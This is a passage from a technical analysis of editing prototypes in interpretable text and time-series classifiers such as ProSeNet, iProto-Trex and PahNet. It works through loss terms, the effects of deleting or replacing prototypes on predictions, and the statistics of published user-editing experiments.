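where sim is the similarity score and λ₆ sets how much the term counts relative to the rest of the loss. The accompanying text describes it as making the prototype more similar to the suggestion. The formula does the opposite, because training minimises the loss and a lower similarity makes this term smaller. It would push the prototype away from the user's sentence until their similarity fell to c. With c = 1 it would do nothing at all, since cosine similarity never exceeds 1 and the maximum would always be 1.

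Adding a minus sign doesn't solve the problem, because −max(sim, c) is still constant when c = 1. The maximum has to become a minimum as well:

−λ₆ · min(sim(p_old, p_new), c).

The corrected form is an interpretation of what the team intended and does not appear in the paper, but it agrees with the text and the reported results. When the user suggested "They offer a bad service" with c = 1, the prototype became that sentence. With c = 0.5 the suggestion had no effect, which Schramowski and colleagues explain by noting that the similarity was already above 0.5. Both results follow from the corrected form and contradict the printed one.

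The paper makes a similar slip when it tries to avoid negative class weights. It restricts them with min(w, 0), which would keep only weights of zero or below, but the weights in its worked examples are all positive. The formula should presumably be max(w, 0).

Suppose the old prototype has a similarity of 0.6 to the suggestion and the user sets c to 0.9. With λ₆ at 0.5, the value the team found performed best, the corrected form of the term starts at −0.30. It falls to −0.45 as the similarity rises to 0.9, then stays there even if the prototype moves closer. Below 0.9, each gain of 0.1 in similarity lowers the term by 0.05, so the prototype keeps approaching the suggestion as long as the other terms in the loss rise by less than that.

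The certainty value c therefore sets where the pull stops but doesn't affect its strength. At a similarity of 0.6, a user who chooses 0.7 gets the same pull as one who chooses 1. λ₆ controls the strength, and the team chose it by comparing the performance of four values from 0 to 1. A user who wants the model to follow a suggestion unless it reduces accuracy would need to lower λ₆, because lowering c only makes the pull stop at a lower similarity.

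Much of the range of the certainty c may be useless in practice. In the restaurant model, any two clearly negative prototypes have a similarity above 0.5, so a certainty of 0.5 or less has no effect when a user suggests replacing one negative sentence with another. At a certainty of 0.9, the prototype became a real review that begins "I really don't recommend this place. The food is not good, service is bad". Its content is closer to the user's sentence, but it is still as long as an ordinary review and contains extra complaints.

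Even with c = 1, a soft replacement differs from a hard edit because the other terms in the loss can keep the prototype some distance from the suggestion. Projection then moves the prototype onto the nearest available sentence. The user's sentence can become the final prototype only if the software includes it among the candidates, as it presumably did in the published example. The team also checks the model on validation data every tenth pass through the training set and keeps the best-performing version. If this rule also applies after an edit, it may select a version from before the prototype reached the user's suggestion.

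### The accuracy cost of readable prototypes

Schramowski and colleagues trained Proto-Trex with and without projection to measure how much projection reduces accuracy. They used SBERT, a version of the BERT language model trained to produce sentence embeddings, and the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs. The figures are balanced accuracies, which weight each class equally, averaged over five runs.

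| Encoder and dataset | Without projection | With projection | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp reviews | 94.13% | 93.59% | 0.54 |
| SBERT, film reviews | 83.23% | 80.05% | 3.18 |
| SBERT, toxic comments | 83.11% | 73.19% | 9.92 |
| CLIP, Yelp reviews | 93.41% | 87.16% | 6.25 |
| CLIP, film reviews | 73.62% | 63.52% | 10.10 |
| CLIP, toxic comments | 80.74% | 67.75% | 12.99 |

The loss of accuracy is negligible for SBERT on Yelp, the source of the paper's restaurant examples, but large for the same encoder on toxic comments. An SBERT classifier without prototypes reaches a balanced accuracy of 84.40 per cent on those comments. Adding a prototype layer lowers this by 1.3 points, and projecting the prototypes to make them readable lowers it by another 9.9. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so projection removes almost a third of the prototype model's advantage over guessing.

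One possible explanation is that satisfied and dissatisfied restaurant customers use much the same phrases, so a real review is nearly always close to the ideal position. Toxic comments range from threats to insults against particular groups, and the average position of such a varied set may be far from any actual comment. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The figures with projection include refitting the output layer, the same step that iProto-Trex takes after a hard edit. So refitting the class weights can fail to make up for badly placed prototypes. However, projection moves all ten prototypes at once, and a user normally changes only one or two, so a typical edit will not necessarily lower the score by ten points. The effect of individual edits is a separate measurement.

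ProSeNet's fine-tuning may recover some of this kind of loss. Each prototype stays tied to a readable sequence while the encoder trains, so the encoder can arrange the other inputs around these fixed sequences. iProto-Trex's encoder can't do this. Comparing the two procedures would require using the same encoder and data for both, and the projection experiment kept the encoder fixed throughout.

Models with shorter prototypes avoid this drawback by leaving out projection. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the encoder and prototypes of four tokens each, Proto-Trex reaches 84.14 per cent on toxic comments. Without projection, however, the prototypes' texts are only approximate, and hard edits are more difficult to interpret, because a transformer encodes each word according to its surroundings. The vector for "really slow service" typed on its own may differ considerably from the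 vector for the same words in the middle of a review.

### Which procedure to use

ProSeNet's procedure is the better choice for an expert who knows exactly which sequences should be prototypes and wants the model retrained around them. An engineer might add a typical run of fault codes that the encoder currently places close to routine entries. Refitting the class weights can't separate two kinds of sequence with nearly the same embedding, but retraining the encoder can. Retraining requires the original training sequences, enough labelled examples to avoid overfitting, and enough computing power to train the encoder after each round of edits. The computation is reasonable for a small recurrent network but demanding for a large transformer.

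Refitting only the output layer suits a team with a large pretrained encoder that already separates the classes well. If the team keeps the embeddings and labels of its training data, the transformer only has to process the user's new sentence. A few hundred labelled examples may be enough to fit 20 class weights, though far too few to retrain the encoder safely. Because refitting is fast, the user can also try several wordings and compare them.

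Relearning takes more computing than a refit because the similarity scores change every time a prototype moves, but the embeddings of whole sentences can still come from storage. Four-token prototypes add more work because the model compares every run of four consecutive tokens with every prototype. A 40-token review contains 37 such runs, so ten prototypes require 370 comparisons per review instead of ten.

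Soft replacement with a certainty of around 0.9 is a sensible starting point for users who have a better sentence in mind but doubt that it should replace the old one exactly. Pruning suits users who only want shorter text. Relearning is best for users who have no replacement in mind and will accept whatever training finds.

None of these procedures works well for adding knowledge that is missing from the training data. Suppose an engineer knows that a certain run of fault codes precedes a failure, but only 5 of 10,000 training logs contain it. Even if the model assigns those five logs zero probability of failure and they match the new prototype perfectly, the average gradient pushing the class weight up is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. An L1 coefficient of 0.001 is enough to keep the weight at zero. The engineer would have to collect more examples, count the existing ones more heavily in the loss,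 or set the class weight by hand.

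## How one edit changes predictions on other inputs

An edit's effect on other inputs depends on how much of the model the software retrains afterwards. Without retraining, the class weights and similarity scores are enough to calculate the effect exactly. Retraining the output layer can shift a deleted prototype's weight to other prototypes, which also changes the scores of inputs that were far from the deleted one. Retraining the encoder can move every embedding, including those of unedited prototypes.

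### Editing without retraining

Take an input x that the model assigns to class y, and let c be a rival class. Prototype i adds a_i(x)W_yi to the score for y and a_i(x)W_ci to the score for c, where a_i(x) is its similarity score with x and W_yi and W_ci are its class weights. Deleting the prototype removes both terms, so y's lead over c shrinks by

a_i(x)(W_yi − W_ci).

With two classes, the prediction flips from y to c exactly when this quantity exceeds the margin. With three or more, the same calculation must be done for every class other than y, because the deletion may change the prediction to a class that ranked below the runner-up. For example, suppose the scores are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.4, and the deleted prototype contributes 1.0 to the first class, 0.9 to the second and nothing to the third. The new scores are 2.0, 1.6 and 2.4, so the classifier now predicts the third class.

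Deleting a prototype can't reduce any margin by more than the difference between the prototype's two class weights, because neither ProSeNet's similarity score nor cosine similarity can exceed 1. The prototype about the lamb and the bar next door had weights of 0.9 and 0.7, so deleting it can flip only reviews with a margin below 0.2.

In a two-class ProSeNet model, a deletion also flips predictions in only one direction. Deleting a prototype that favours the positive class can only turn positive predictions negative, which corrects some false positives and creates some false negatives. If 30 reviews flip and 20 of them are actually negative, the model gains 20 correct predictions and loses 10. That ratio can't be determined from the prototype's text, because it depends on the reviews that lie near the prototype and have small margins.

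Explanations don't always rank prototypes by these effects. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, point out that two text classifiers, ProtoTex and proto-lm, select prototypes to display by distance, without using the class weights. The researchers recommend ranking prototypes by their similarity score multiplied by their weight for the predicted class, and allowing only positive weights.

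That is a better ranking, but it still leaves out the rival class. A prototype with a similarity score of 0.9 and weights of 3.0 for the predicted class and 2.8 for its rival contributes 2.7 to the prediction, but deleting it reduces the margin by only 0.18. Another with a similarity score of 0.6 and weights of 1.0 and 0 contributes only 0.6, but deleting it reduces the margin by 0.6. Ranking the prototypes by a_i(x)(W_yi − W_ci) is a better way to find which deletion would change the prediction. This also works for negative weights. If a prototype has a weight of 1 for the predicted class and −2 for the rival, the difference is 3, so deleting it reduces the margin by three times its contribution to the predicted class.

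The similarity scores in this calculation have to come from the prototype's actual vector. For each prototype in ProtoTex and proto-lm, Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between its vector and the encoding of the text displayed for it. They found a gap for every prototype on both datasets they tried. If you computed the scores from the encoding of the displayed text in such a model, you would be predicting the effect of deleting a slightly different prototype.

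A new prototype does not affect predictions until it has a nonzero class weight. While its weights are all zero, it contributes a_j(x) × 0 = 0 to every score, even for an input identical to it. It still has a neighbourhood as soon as it is added, because neighbourhoods depend only on distances.

If the user gives a new prototype a weight of w for class c and zero for class y, the prototype flips an input from y to c when a_j(x)w exceeds the input's margin. To flip a review with a similarity score of 0.8 and a margin of 1.2, w must be above 1.5. At that weight, the prototype also flips any review with a similarity score of 0.5 and a margin below 0.75, even if the user didn't intend to change it.

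Replacing a prototype while keeping its class weights changes an input's margin between two classes by the change in its similarity score times the difference between the prototype's weights for those classes. For cosine similarity, the score can change by at most √(2 − 2s), where s is the cosine between the old and new prototypes. At iProto-Trex's default threshold of 0.8 for shortened prototypes, that limit is 0.63. If the prototype's class weights differ by 3, shortening it can't change the predicted class of a review with a margin above 1.9. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowers that margin to 0.95. These limits hold only until the output layer is refitted.

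### A worked deletion

The paper that introduced ProSeNet explains one negative prediction by two prototypes, here called A and B:

0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.78.

To show the effect of a deletion, we add an invented prototype C, which contributes 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675 to the positive class, and assume that nothing else contributes to either score. The negative class then leads by a margin of about 1.10 and has a probability of 0.75. Deleting A removes 1.45 from the negative score, which is more than the margin. The negative score falls to 0.33, the probability of the negative class falls to 0.41, and the prediction changes to positive.

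Refitting the output layer can undo the flip by raising B's weight. B's similarity score is 0.30, so its weight must rise from 1.1 to above 2.25 for its contribution to exceed C's 0.675. Refitting could also lower C's weight from 1.5 to below 0.73, or change both weights by smaller amounts.

Any of these changes also affects other reviews. The table shows the original review and two invented ones before the deletion, after it, and after a later refit that raises B's weight to 2.4. The last three columns give the negative score minus the positive score, so a number below zero means a positive prediction.

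| Review | Similarity to A, B, C | Original model | A deleted | B's weight raised to 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.69, 0.30, 0.45 | 1.10 | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| Review close to B and C | 0.05, 0.70, 0.80 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.48 |
| Review close to A only | 0.80, 0.05, 0.12 | 1.56 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

The original review narrowly returns to the negative class. The review close to A stays positive because it is too unlike B for B's higher weight to change its class. The review close to B and C is the most troubling case. It barely resembles A and kept its class when A was deleted, but it flips to negative because of B's higher weight.

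The deletion alone changed two of the three predictions. After the refit, two predictions differ from the original model's, but not the same two. Checking only the reviews near A would have missed one of them.

### Which inputs a prototype affects

ProSeNet scores the similarity between an input and a prototype as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. The score falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.018 at a distance of 2, so deleting a prototype without retraining mainly affects inputs close to it. If the prototype's weights for two classes differ by g, and the model favors one of those classes over the other by a margin of m, the deletion flips the prediction only if the input is within √(ln(g/m)) of the prototype.

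For prototype A, with g = 2.1, the radius is 1.20 for reviews with a margin of 0.5 and 0.58 for those with a margin of 1.5. No review with a margin of 2.1 or more can flip. Doubling g to 4.2 increases the radius at a margin of 0.5 only from 1.20 to 1.46, so even a large class weight doesn't extend the effect very far. The larger radius may still cover many more reviews if they are densely packed at that distance.

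This locality depends on the scale of the embeddings, which training determines. If the encoder doubled the length of every vector, two points that were 1 apart would be 2 apart, and their similarity score would drop from 0.37 to 0.018. Their cosine similarity would stay the same.

Cosine similarity falls slowly as the angle between two vectors grows. It is 0.87 at 30 degrees and still 0.5 at 60. Under the same flip condition, with weights that differ by 2.1 and a margin of 0.5, deleting a prototype flips the prediction for any review whose cosine with it is above 0.24, that is, any review within 76 degrees of it. One negative prototype in the restaurant model has a class weight of 6.95. Deleting that prototype without retraining would lower the negative score by about 3.5 for any review that has a cosine of 0.5 with it.

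The sentence-level version of Proto-Trex has a simple form that makes this clearer. If u is the input's embedding scaled to length 1 and q_i is prototype i scaled in the same way, the score for class c is

z_c = Σ_i W_ci (u·q_i) = u·(Σ_i W_ci q_i).

The sum in brackets is one fixed vector per class, so the network above the encoder is a linear classifier. Deleting a prototype changes that vector and tilts the boundary between the classes. Every input's score changes unless its embedding is at a right angle to the prototype. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative, so deleting a positive prototype raises the input's score for the positive class. So the rule that a deletion flips predictions in only one direction doesn't always hold for cosine similarity.

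Ley and colleagues make cosine similarity more local in their language models by setting negative similarities to zero and using only the most similar prototypes at each position. Their large-scale models use 32 out of 16,384. A text classifier with ten prototypes could do the same with, say, the top three. Deleting a prototype would then leave an input's scores unchanged unless that prototype was among its top three. If it was, the fourth would replace it and immediately start contributing to the scores, without any retraining.

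Using only a few prototypes at a time doesn't stop inputs from sharing them. Ley and colleagues trained a small language model on simple stories with 16 of 1,024 prototypes active at each position, and about 73 per cent of the token pairs they sampled shared at least one active prototype. Without the training terms that cluster inputs around prototypes, the figure was 93 per cent. A classifier's overlap could be quite different, but these results suggest that one prototype can affect many predictions even when each prediction uses only a few.

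### How other prototypes take over

When the output layer is refitted, other prototypes can make up for a deleted one only if they respond to the same inputs. One way to measure this overlap is to multiply two prototypes' similarity scores for each input and add up the products over the training data. Ley and colleagues call the matrix of these sums co-usage. They show that, with the activations held fixed, prototypes interact in the curvature of their reconstruction and clustering losses only through this matrix. Their result concerns the prototypes' positions, but the same kind of matrix appears when a classifier's weights are refitted.

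To a first approximation, refitting replaces the deleted contribution with the closest match that the remaining similarity scores can produce. For a two-class model, refitting weights the mismatch on each input by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of one class. This weight is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99, so refitting preserves the scores of uncertain inputs more closely than those of confidently classified inputs.

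One prototype can closely substitute for another. For example, three equally uncertain reviews might have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with prototype D, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0 with prototype E. The prototypes' co-usage is 1.44 and the sum of E's squared scores is 1.45, so the best substitute for D is 1.44/1.45, or 0.99, times E. If D had a weight of 3, deleting it and raising E's weight by 2.98 would change the three reviews' scores by −0.32, +0.28 and −0.30. Without the increase in E's weight, the first two reviews would lose 2.7 and 2.4. The remaining changes are much smaller but can still flip a review with a small margin, so a refit can keep accuracy steady while individual predictions change.

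After a prototype is deleted, scores are hardest to restore for inputs that resemble it more than its substitute. For example, a cosine model might have two prototypes with a cosine similarity of 0.8, one of which has a weight of 5. If that one is deleted, raising the other's weight by 4 exactly restores the score of a review that points in the same direction as the remaining prototype. But a review that points in the deleted prototype's direction loses 5 and regains only 3.2.

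Duplicates are the extreme case, because one copy with the combined weight of both produces the same predictions. If two copies of a misleading prototype each have a weight of 2 and a user deletes one, refitting can raise the other's weight to 4 and completely undo the effect of the deletion. An L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, because the weights sum to 4 either way. A penalty on squared weights would rise from 8 to 16 and so favour a smaller weight.

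The L1 penalty is also the same however two exact duplicates divide their weight, so one might have the full weight of 4 and the other none. Deleting the copy with no weight would change nothing, while deleting the other would cause a large change that disappeared after refitting. To remove the behaviour, the user has to delete both copies and check whether any remaining prototype is close enough to replace them.

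Sometimes the remaining prototypes can't make up for the ones removed. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a skin-cancer image classifier with 21 prototypes, whose accuracy fell substantially when ten of them were removed. The researchers then sampled 25 more prototypes and removed nine of these because they focused mainly on the image background. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and matched the original's accuracy. The accuracy figure would not have revealed the nine faulty prototypes if they had been left in.

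A model can compensate for a removed prototype without further training. The language models of Ley and colleagues have a residual term for what the prototypes leave unexplained, and the team keeps it constant when removing a prototype's contribution. If the software recalculated the residual after the removal, the residual would absorb exactly what the prototype had contributed and the output would stay the same. Anyone who adds a residual path to a prototype classifier needs to check whether their code keeps the residual constant or recalculates it.

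### How the weights moved in iProto-Trex

Friedrich and colleagues publish one example of this shift of weight. The input is the complaint about staff with limited knowledge. The user replaced the prototype that began "They literally treat you like you are bothering them" with "They offer a bad service." The table shows the similarity score, class weight and contribution of the top three prototypes before and after the edit. The published contributions differ slightly from the products of similarity and weight because of rounding.

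| Prototype | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prototype | 0.58 × 6.95 = 4.01 | 0.50 × 3.25 = 1.63 |
| "They sat us 30 minutes late" | 0.38 × 2.61 = 1.00 | 0.38 × 4.17 = 1.58 |
| "This place is horrible" | 0.36 × 2.02 = 0.73 | 0.36 × 3.01 = 1.08 |
| Total | 5.74 | 4.29 |

The edited prototype's contribution fell by 2.38. The other two prototypes offset 0.93 of that drop, or 39 per cent, entirely through their higher class weights.

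Most of the drop in the edited prototype's own contribution to this review also came from refitting its class weight, rather than from the user's new wording. With the old weight of 6.95, the new sentence would have contributed 0.50 × 6.95 = 3.48, only about 0.5 less than the old one. Refitting lowered the weight to 3.25, which reduced the contribution by another 1.85.

The same weights can affect other reviews very differently. An invented complaint about a long wait has a similarity score of 0.5 to the edited prototype before and after the change, 0.9 to "They sat us 30 minutes late" and 0.5 to "This place is horrible". Its total from these three prototypes barely changes, from 6.83 to 6.88. A complaint about rude staff, with a score of 0.9 to the edited prototype and 0.5 to each of the other two, falls from 8.57 to 6.52. The higher weights of the unedited prototypes prevent a drop for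 the review about waiting but do much less to limit the drop for the one about staff.

This single query is not a controlled test and can't establish how much weight usually moves or why. The table gives only three of the ten prototypes and their weights for the predicted class, too few to calculate the margin. The drop from 5.74 to 4.29 could have made the prediction less certain, or changes on the positive side could have offset it. The paper has no comparable table for a model whose output layer was retrained without an edit, so some of the change may have come from the extra training.

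The review about good food and kind service gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. The visible edits in that example only shortened texts, yet the contribution of "Oliver Rocks!" fell below 0.52, the fourth-highest. If its similarity score stayed near 0.52, its class weight must have fallen from 8.07 to about 1 or less. The weights of two other prototypes, "I found this place very inviting" and "This place is really high quality", rose from 1.21 to 2.10 and from 1.16 to 2.13. Large weights fell and small ones rose in both examples, which might reflect the edits, the retraining or the choice of examples.

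### When the encoder changes too

Retraining the encoder gives the model another way to compensate. In the worked example, B's weight had to rise above 2.25 to undo the flip. With B's weight still at 1.1, the encoder could also undo it by reducing the distance between the review and B from 1.10 to 0.70, which raises their similarity score from 0.30 to above 0.61. Reviews with nearly the same embedding would probably move closer to B too, including some that should be classified as positive.

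Unedited prototypes can also have a large effect when they move. If the distance between a review and an unedited prototype falls from 1.5 to 1.0, their similarity score rises from 0.11 to 0.37. With a class weight of 3, the prototype adds almost 0.8 more to the class score. A user would not see this change by comparing the two lists of prototypes.

ProSeNet's similarity score changes fastest when an input is about 0.71 from a prototype. Moving a review 0.1 closer raises the score by 0.085 if it starts at a distance of 0.7, but by only 0.01 if it starts at 0.1 and 0.001 if it starts at 2.5. Inputs at intermediate distances, which are neither typical of the prototype nor clearly unlike it, may change class after retraining.

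Movement in the embedding space affects predictions only when it changes the distances between inputs and prototypes. If the encoder shifts every input and prototype by the same vector, the distances and predictions stay the same. Comparing the old and new embeddings directly could therefore show a large change even though the predictions are identical. It is more reliable to compare the similarity scores and class weights.

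Deleting a prototype doesn't erase its influence on an encoder that was trained with it. Ley and colleagues tested how well the similarity between two internal states predicted whether they would share active prototypes at the output. In a model trained with prototypes from the start, the measure rose from 0.718 at the tenth layer to 0.939 near the output, compared with 0.296 to 0.597 in an ordinary model. The prototypes had evidently shaped the layers beneath them. If a sequence classifier's encoder behaves similarly, it may keep grouping inputs around a deleted prototype, at least until further training separates them.

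The change in each score can only be measured after this retraining. No formula like the flip condition can predict it from the original model alone, because the new embeddings depend on the training data and the path training takes. Retraining the encoder would probably change some predictions even without an edit, so a fair measurement also needs a copy of the model retrained in the same way with its prototypes unedited.

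## What the published experiments measured

Three studies report a sequence classifier's accuracy before and after an edit to its prototypes. Only the iProto-Trex study includes a copy of the model that the researchers retrained without an edit, and only the ProSeNet study asked outsiders to judge the prototypes. The third study, on heart recordings, reports by far the largest gain in accuracy.

### ProSeNet's crowd workers

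In *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019), Ming, Xu and colleagues tested whether people would match a review with the same prototype as the model. Their classifier of short Yelp reviews had 80 prototypes with class weights large enough to matter. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each question, workers read a review and three prototypes, then chose the prototype that expressed the most similar sentiment or "None of the above". One of the three was the prototype with the highest similarity score in the model, and the other two were picked at random from the rest.

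The researchers split the 70 questions among four questionnaires, and 20 people answered each questionnaire. The researchers added three check questions to each questionnaire, such as a repeat of an earlier question with its options in a new order, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed more than one check. They took the most popular answer to each question as the correct one, then discarded the answers of anyone who agreed with fewer than half of these. This left an average of 12.5 valid answers per question.

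The researchers then edited the prototypes themselves. For each question the model had got wrong, they looked at the prototype it had chosen and applied their rule for deleting or replacing it. They replaced 13 prototypes with sentences from the validation data, deleted 5, and fine-tuned the model. A second round of questions, run the same way, produced 12.3 valid answers per question.

| | Before the edits | After the edits |
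|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the workers' majority | 61.8% | 68.2% |
| Average worker agrees with the majority | 66.7% | 69.8% |
| "None of the above" | 13.1% | 13.1% |

Test accuracy rose by 0.1 per cent, which is no larger than the usual variation. Over ten random splits of the data, the same kind of model averaged 95.5 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Agreement with the workers measures the explanations and has little to do with whether the predictions are right. In the published example question, the review praises the food and service, and all three prototypes are enthusiastic too. A model that picked a different prototype from the one the workers chose would still classify the review as positive. The questions also leave out the class weights, so workers could judge a prototype to be a good match for the review even if it contributed very little to the prediction.

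### A gain of about four questions

Ming and colleagues call the rise in agreement significant but report no statistical test. They left out the questions for which "None of the above" was the most popular answer. If those made up 13.1 per cent of the 70 questions, about 61 remained in each round. The model agreed with the majority on about 38 of them before the edits and 42 after.

If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is

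√(0.618 × 0.382 / 61 + 0.682 × 0.318 / 61) = 0.086,

or 8.6 percentage points. The gain of 6.4 points is smaller than that, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to +23. Having 12 answers per question doesn't narrow the interval much. More answers make the majority's choice more reliable, but the model still gets only one right or wrong result per question.

The paper doesn't specify whether the second round used the same reviews. If it did, the two rounds could be compared question by question, which is a more sensitive test. At best, four questions went from disagreement to agreement and none went the other way. Even if the edits had no effect, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so this would be weak evidence. Reusing the reviews would also make the test less fair, because the researchers had chosen their edits to fix the model's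 mistakes on those reviews.

The workers also agreed with each other more in the second round. Clearer prototypes could explain this, but so could easier questions, and the edits may have made the questions easier. The researchers grouped reviews by their nearest prototype and sampled questions from the groups. When they deleted five poor prototypes, the reviews in those groups moved to the groups of other prototypes. If each group supplied roughly one question, the deletions would have removed a few of the hardest questions from the sample.

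The study lacks two controls, a model fine-tuned for just as long with its original prototypes and a model with 18 random edits. The second would show whether it matters which prototypes the editors choose. The paper also combines all the questions into one agreement figure. Separate figures for reviews matched with edited and unedited prototypes would have given some idea of how far the edits' effect on explanations reached.

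*ProtoryNet* used the same question format with ten Yelp questions per model and found higher agreement than for ProSeNet. With ten questions, the standard error of each model's agreement is about 15 points. In a second task, users looked at three wrong predictions and tried to identify the badly matched prototype. Their consensus agreed with the researchers' own choice, so people can apparently spot a bad match when they already know that the prediction is wrong. The researchers do not describe trying to replace the prototype to see whether the prediction improved.

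### One prototype edited nine ways

Friedrich and colleagues tried each of iProto-Trex's operations on a single prototype in their SBERT model of Yelp reviews. The prototype was the rambling complaint about customer service and safety features, and the suggested replacement was "They offer a bad service."

| Change to the model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.64% |
| Retrain the output layer without an edit | 93.64% |
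| Shorten the prototype | 93.64% |
| Delete the prototype | 93.61% |
| Add the new sentence and keep the old prototype | 93.79% |
| Replace the prototype with the new sentence | 93.78% |
| Relearn the prototype from a fresh start | 93.80% |
| Relearn the prototype from its old position | 93.81% |
| Soft replacement with certainty 0.5 | 93.81% |
| Soft replacement with certainty 0.9 | 93.79% |
| Soft replacement with certainty 1 | 93.79% |

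The second row is a control that the ProSeNet study lacked. The team retrained the output layer for as long as in the other rows, and accuracy stayed at 93.64 per cent. Extra training therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains further down the table.

However, the largest gain is only 0.17 points, and the team reports a spread of ±0.16 for the same type of model over five training runs. The test set contains at most 30,000 reviews, so a gain of 0.15 points is at most about 45 reviews. The spread may overstate the noise in this table, because it comes from models trained separately, while the edited versions presumably all started from one model. The gains may be real, since accuracy rose by at least 0.14 points in every row where the model got a new prototype and in none of the others.

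If the gain is real, it came from having a different prototype, and little of it was due to the user's sentence. Relearning the prototype, which uses no text from the user, did just as well as inserting "They offer a bad service".

No real users took part. The team supplied the replacement on behalf of an imagined user who disliked the prototype, so the experiment measured how each operation affects accuracy but not whether readers prefer the result. The team also tested only one prototype, which they picked because it was influential, and another might behave differently.

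The paper compares the models before and after interaction, using three datasets and two encoders. Each number below is an average over five runs.

| Encoder and dataset | Before interaction | After interaction |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp reviews | 93.59 ± 0.16 | 93.81 ± 0.03 |
| SBERT, film reviews | 80.05 ± 0.26 | 80.24 ± 0.31 |
| SBERT, toxic comments | 73.19 ± 0.71 | 73.36 ± 0.78 |
| GPT-2, Yelp reviews | 95.32 ± 0.06 | 95.25 ± 0.11 |
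| GPT-2, film reviews | 84.57 ± 0.31 | 84.80 ± 0.17 |
| GPT-2, toxic comments | 84.14 ± 0.88 | 84.51 ± 0.93 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons, so Friedrich and colleagues suggest that users may be able to improve performance. Only the first gain is larger than the spreads reported with it. The paper doesn't list the edits behind these averages, and this comparison doesn't include a retrained copy. The figures are therefore better evidence that interaction did no harm than that it helped.

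### Taking away each review's top prototype

Another test in the same paper had much more dramatic results. For each film review, the team removed the prototype ranked highest in the explanation and checked whether the prediction was still correct.

| Model | Accuracy with all prototypes | Accuracy without each review's top prototype |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 80.05% | 69.66% |
| SBERT after interaction | 80.24% | 70.76% |
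| GPT-2 | 84.57% | 49.91% |
| GPT-2 after interaction | 84.80% | 55.74% |

Guessing between two classes would give 50 per cent, so the GPT-2 model did no better than chance. The test checked whether the prototypes in an explanation drive the prediction, and the result is good evidence that they do.

The test removes a different prototype for each review and puts it back before the next one, so deleting a single prototype from a GPT-2 model would not necessarily cause the same 35-point drop. Suppose a positive and a negative review each have a margin of 1, and each gets a contribution of 1.5 from its top prototype. In the test, both predictions flip because each review loses its top prototype. Deleting only the positive review's top prototype would flip only that review's prediction. The negative review's margin would probably grow, because the deletion removes support for the other class.

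In a model where each prototype counts for only one class and all similarities are positive, the test flips the predictions for exactly those reviews that at least one of the ten possible deletions would flip. The number of flips is therefore an upper limit on how many predictions any one deletion could change without retraining. Permanently deleting a prototype in iProto-Trex also involves refitting the output layer, so the remaining prototypes can partly make up for the deleted one.

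The fall in accuracy is only the net result of the flips, since changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. If the two classes are the same size, GPT-2's fall of 34.66 points means that at least about 35 per cent of its predictions changed. The share would be about 66 per cent if every prediction that was initially wrong had also become right. Wrong predictions often have small margins, which make them easier to flip, so the true figure is probably above the minimum.

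Deleting one influential prototype and refitting the output layer lowered accuracy on Yelp by only 0.03 points, compared with a 10-point fall for SBERT on film reviews. The two results come from different datasets and different kinds of removal, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the refit. That would take the Yelp model's accuracy after the deletion but before the refit, which the paper doesn't report.

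The falls were slightly smaller after interaction, at 9.5 points for SBERT and 29.1 for GPT-2. This may mean that the edited models relied a little less on a single prototype, but the paper does not report the spread of these figures.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much the predicted class's probability drops when the words that human annotators marked as the reason for the label are removed from the review. The drop went from 0.22 to 0.21 for SBERT and from 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-2, so on average interaction hardly changed how much the models depended on those words. This is one of the few published measurements other than accuracy that compare a text model's behaviour before and after prototype editing.

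### Adding heartbeats to a medical classifier

*Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger effect on accuracy. Its model, PahNet, classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs) as normal, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) or some other rhythm. PahNet's design is close to ProSeNet's, with an attention layer that gives more weight to the informative parts of each heartbeat.

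The method lets people add prototypes, validate existing ones and remove bad ones, with fine-tuning after each change. The experiment focused on adding prototypes. Ten volunteers from the researchers' laboratory took a training session on ECGs and worked in five pairs. The software first excluded every signal within a distance of 2 of an existing prototype. The pairs searched the remaining signals for some that were typical of the data but unlike the current prototypes, and medical experts approved the final choices. The paper shows nine of the chosen prototypes.

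The team applied the same process to ProSeNet and to *ProtoryNet*'s model. The macro-F1 score in the table combines precision and recall and weights the three classes equally.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PahNet | 81.01% | 84.14% | 81.04% | 82.35% |
| ProSeNet | 80.60% | 83.76% | 78.19% | 81.63% |
| ProtoryNet | 77.14% | 81.34% | 73.63% | 80.64% |

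The dataset has about 122,000 heartbeats, and a fifth of them form the test set. PahNet's gain of 3.1 points comes to almost 770 test heartbeats, which is far too many to be chance if the heartbeats are independent. They aren't fully independent, because they come from 8,528 recordings, with about 14 heartbeats in each. The researchers also seem to have split the data by heartbeat rather than by patient, so a new prototype could match some test heartbeats well because both came from the same patient.

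Xie and colleagues report no model that they retrained without new prototypes, so it is unclear why all three models improved by similar amounts, 3 to 4 points. The new prototypes may help any prototype network, or any of these networks may improve with another round of training.

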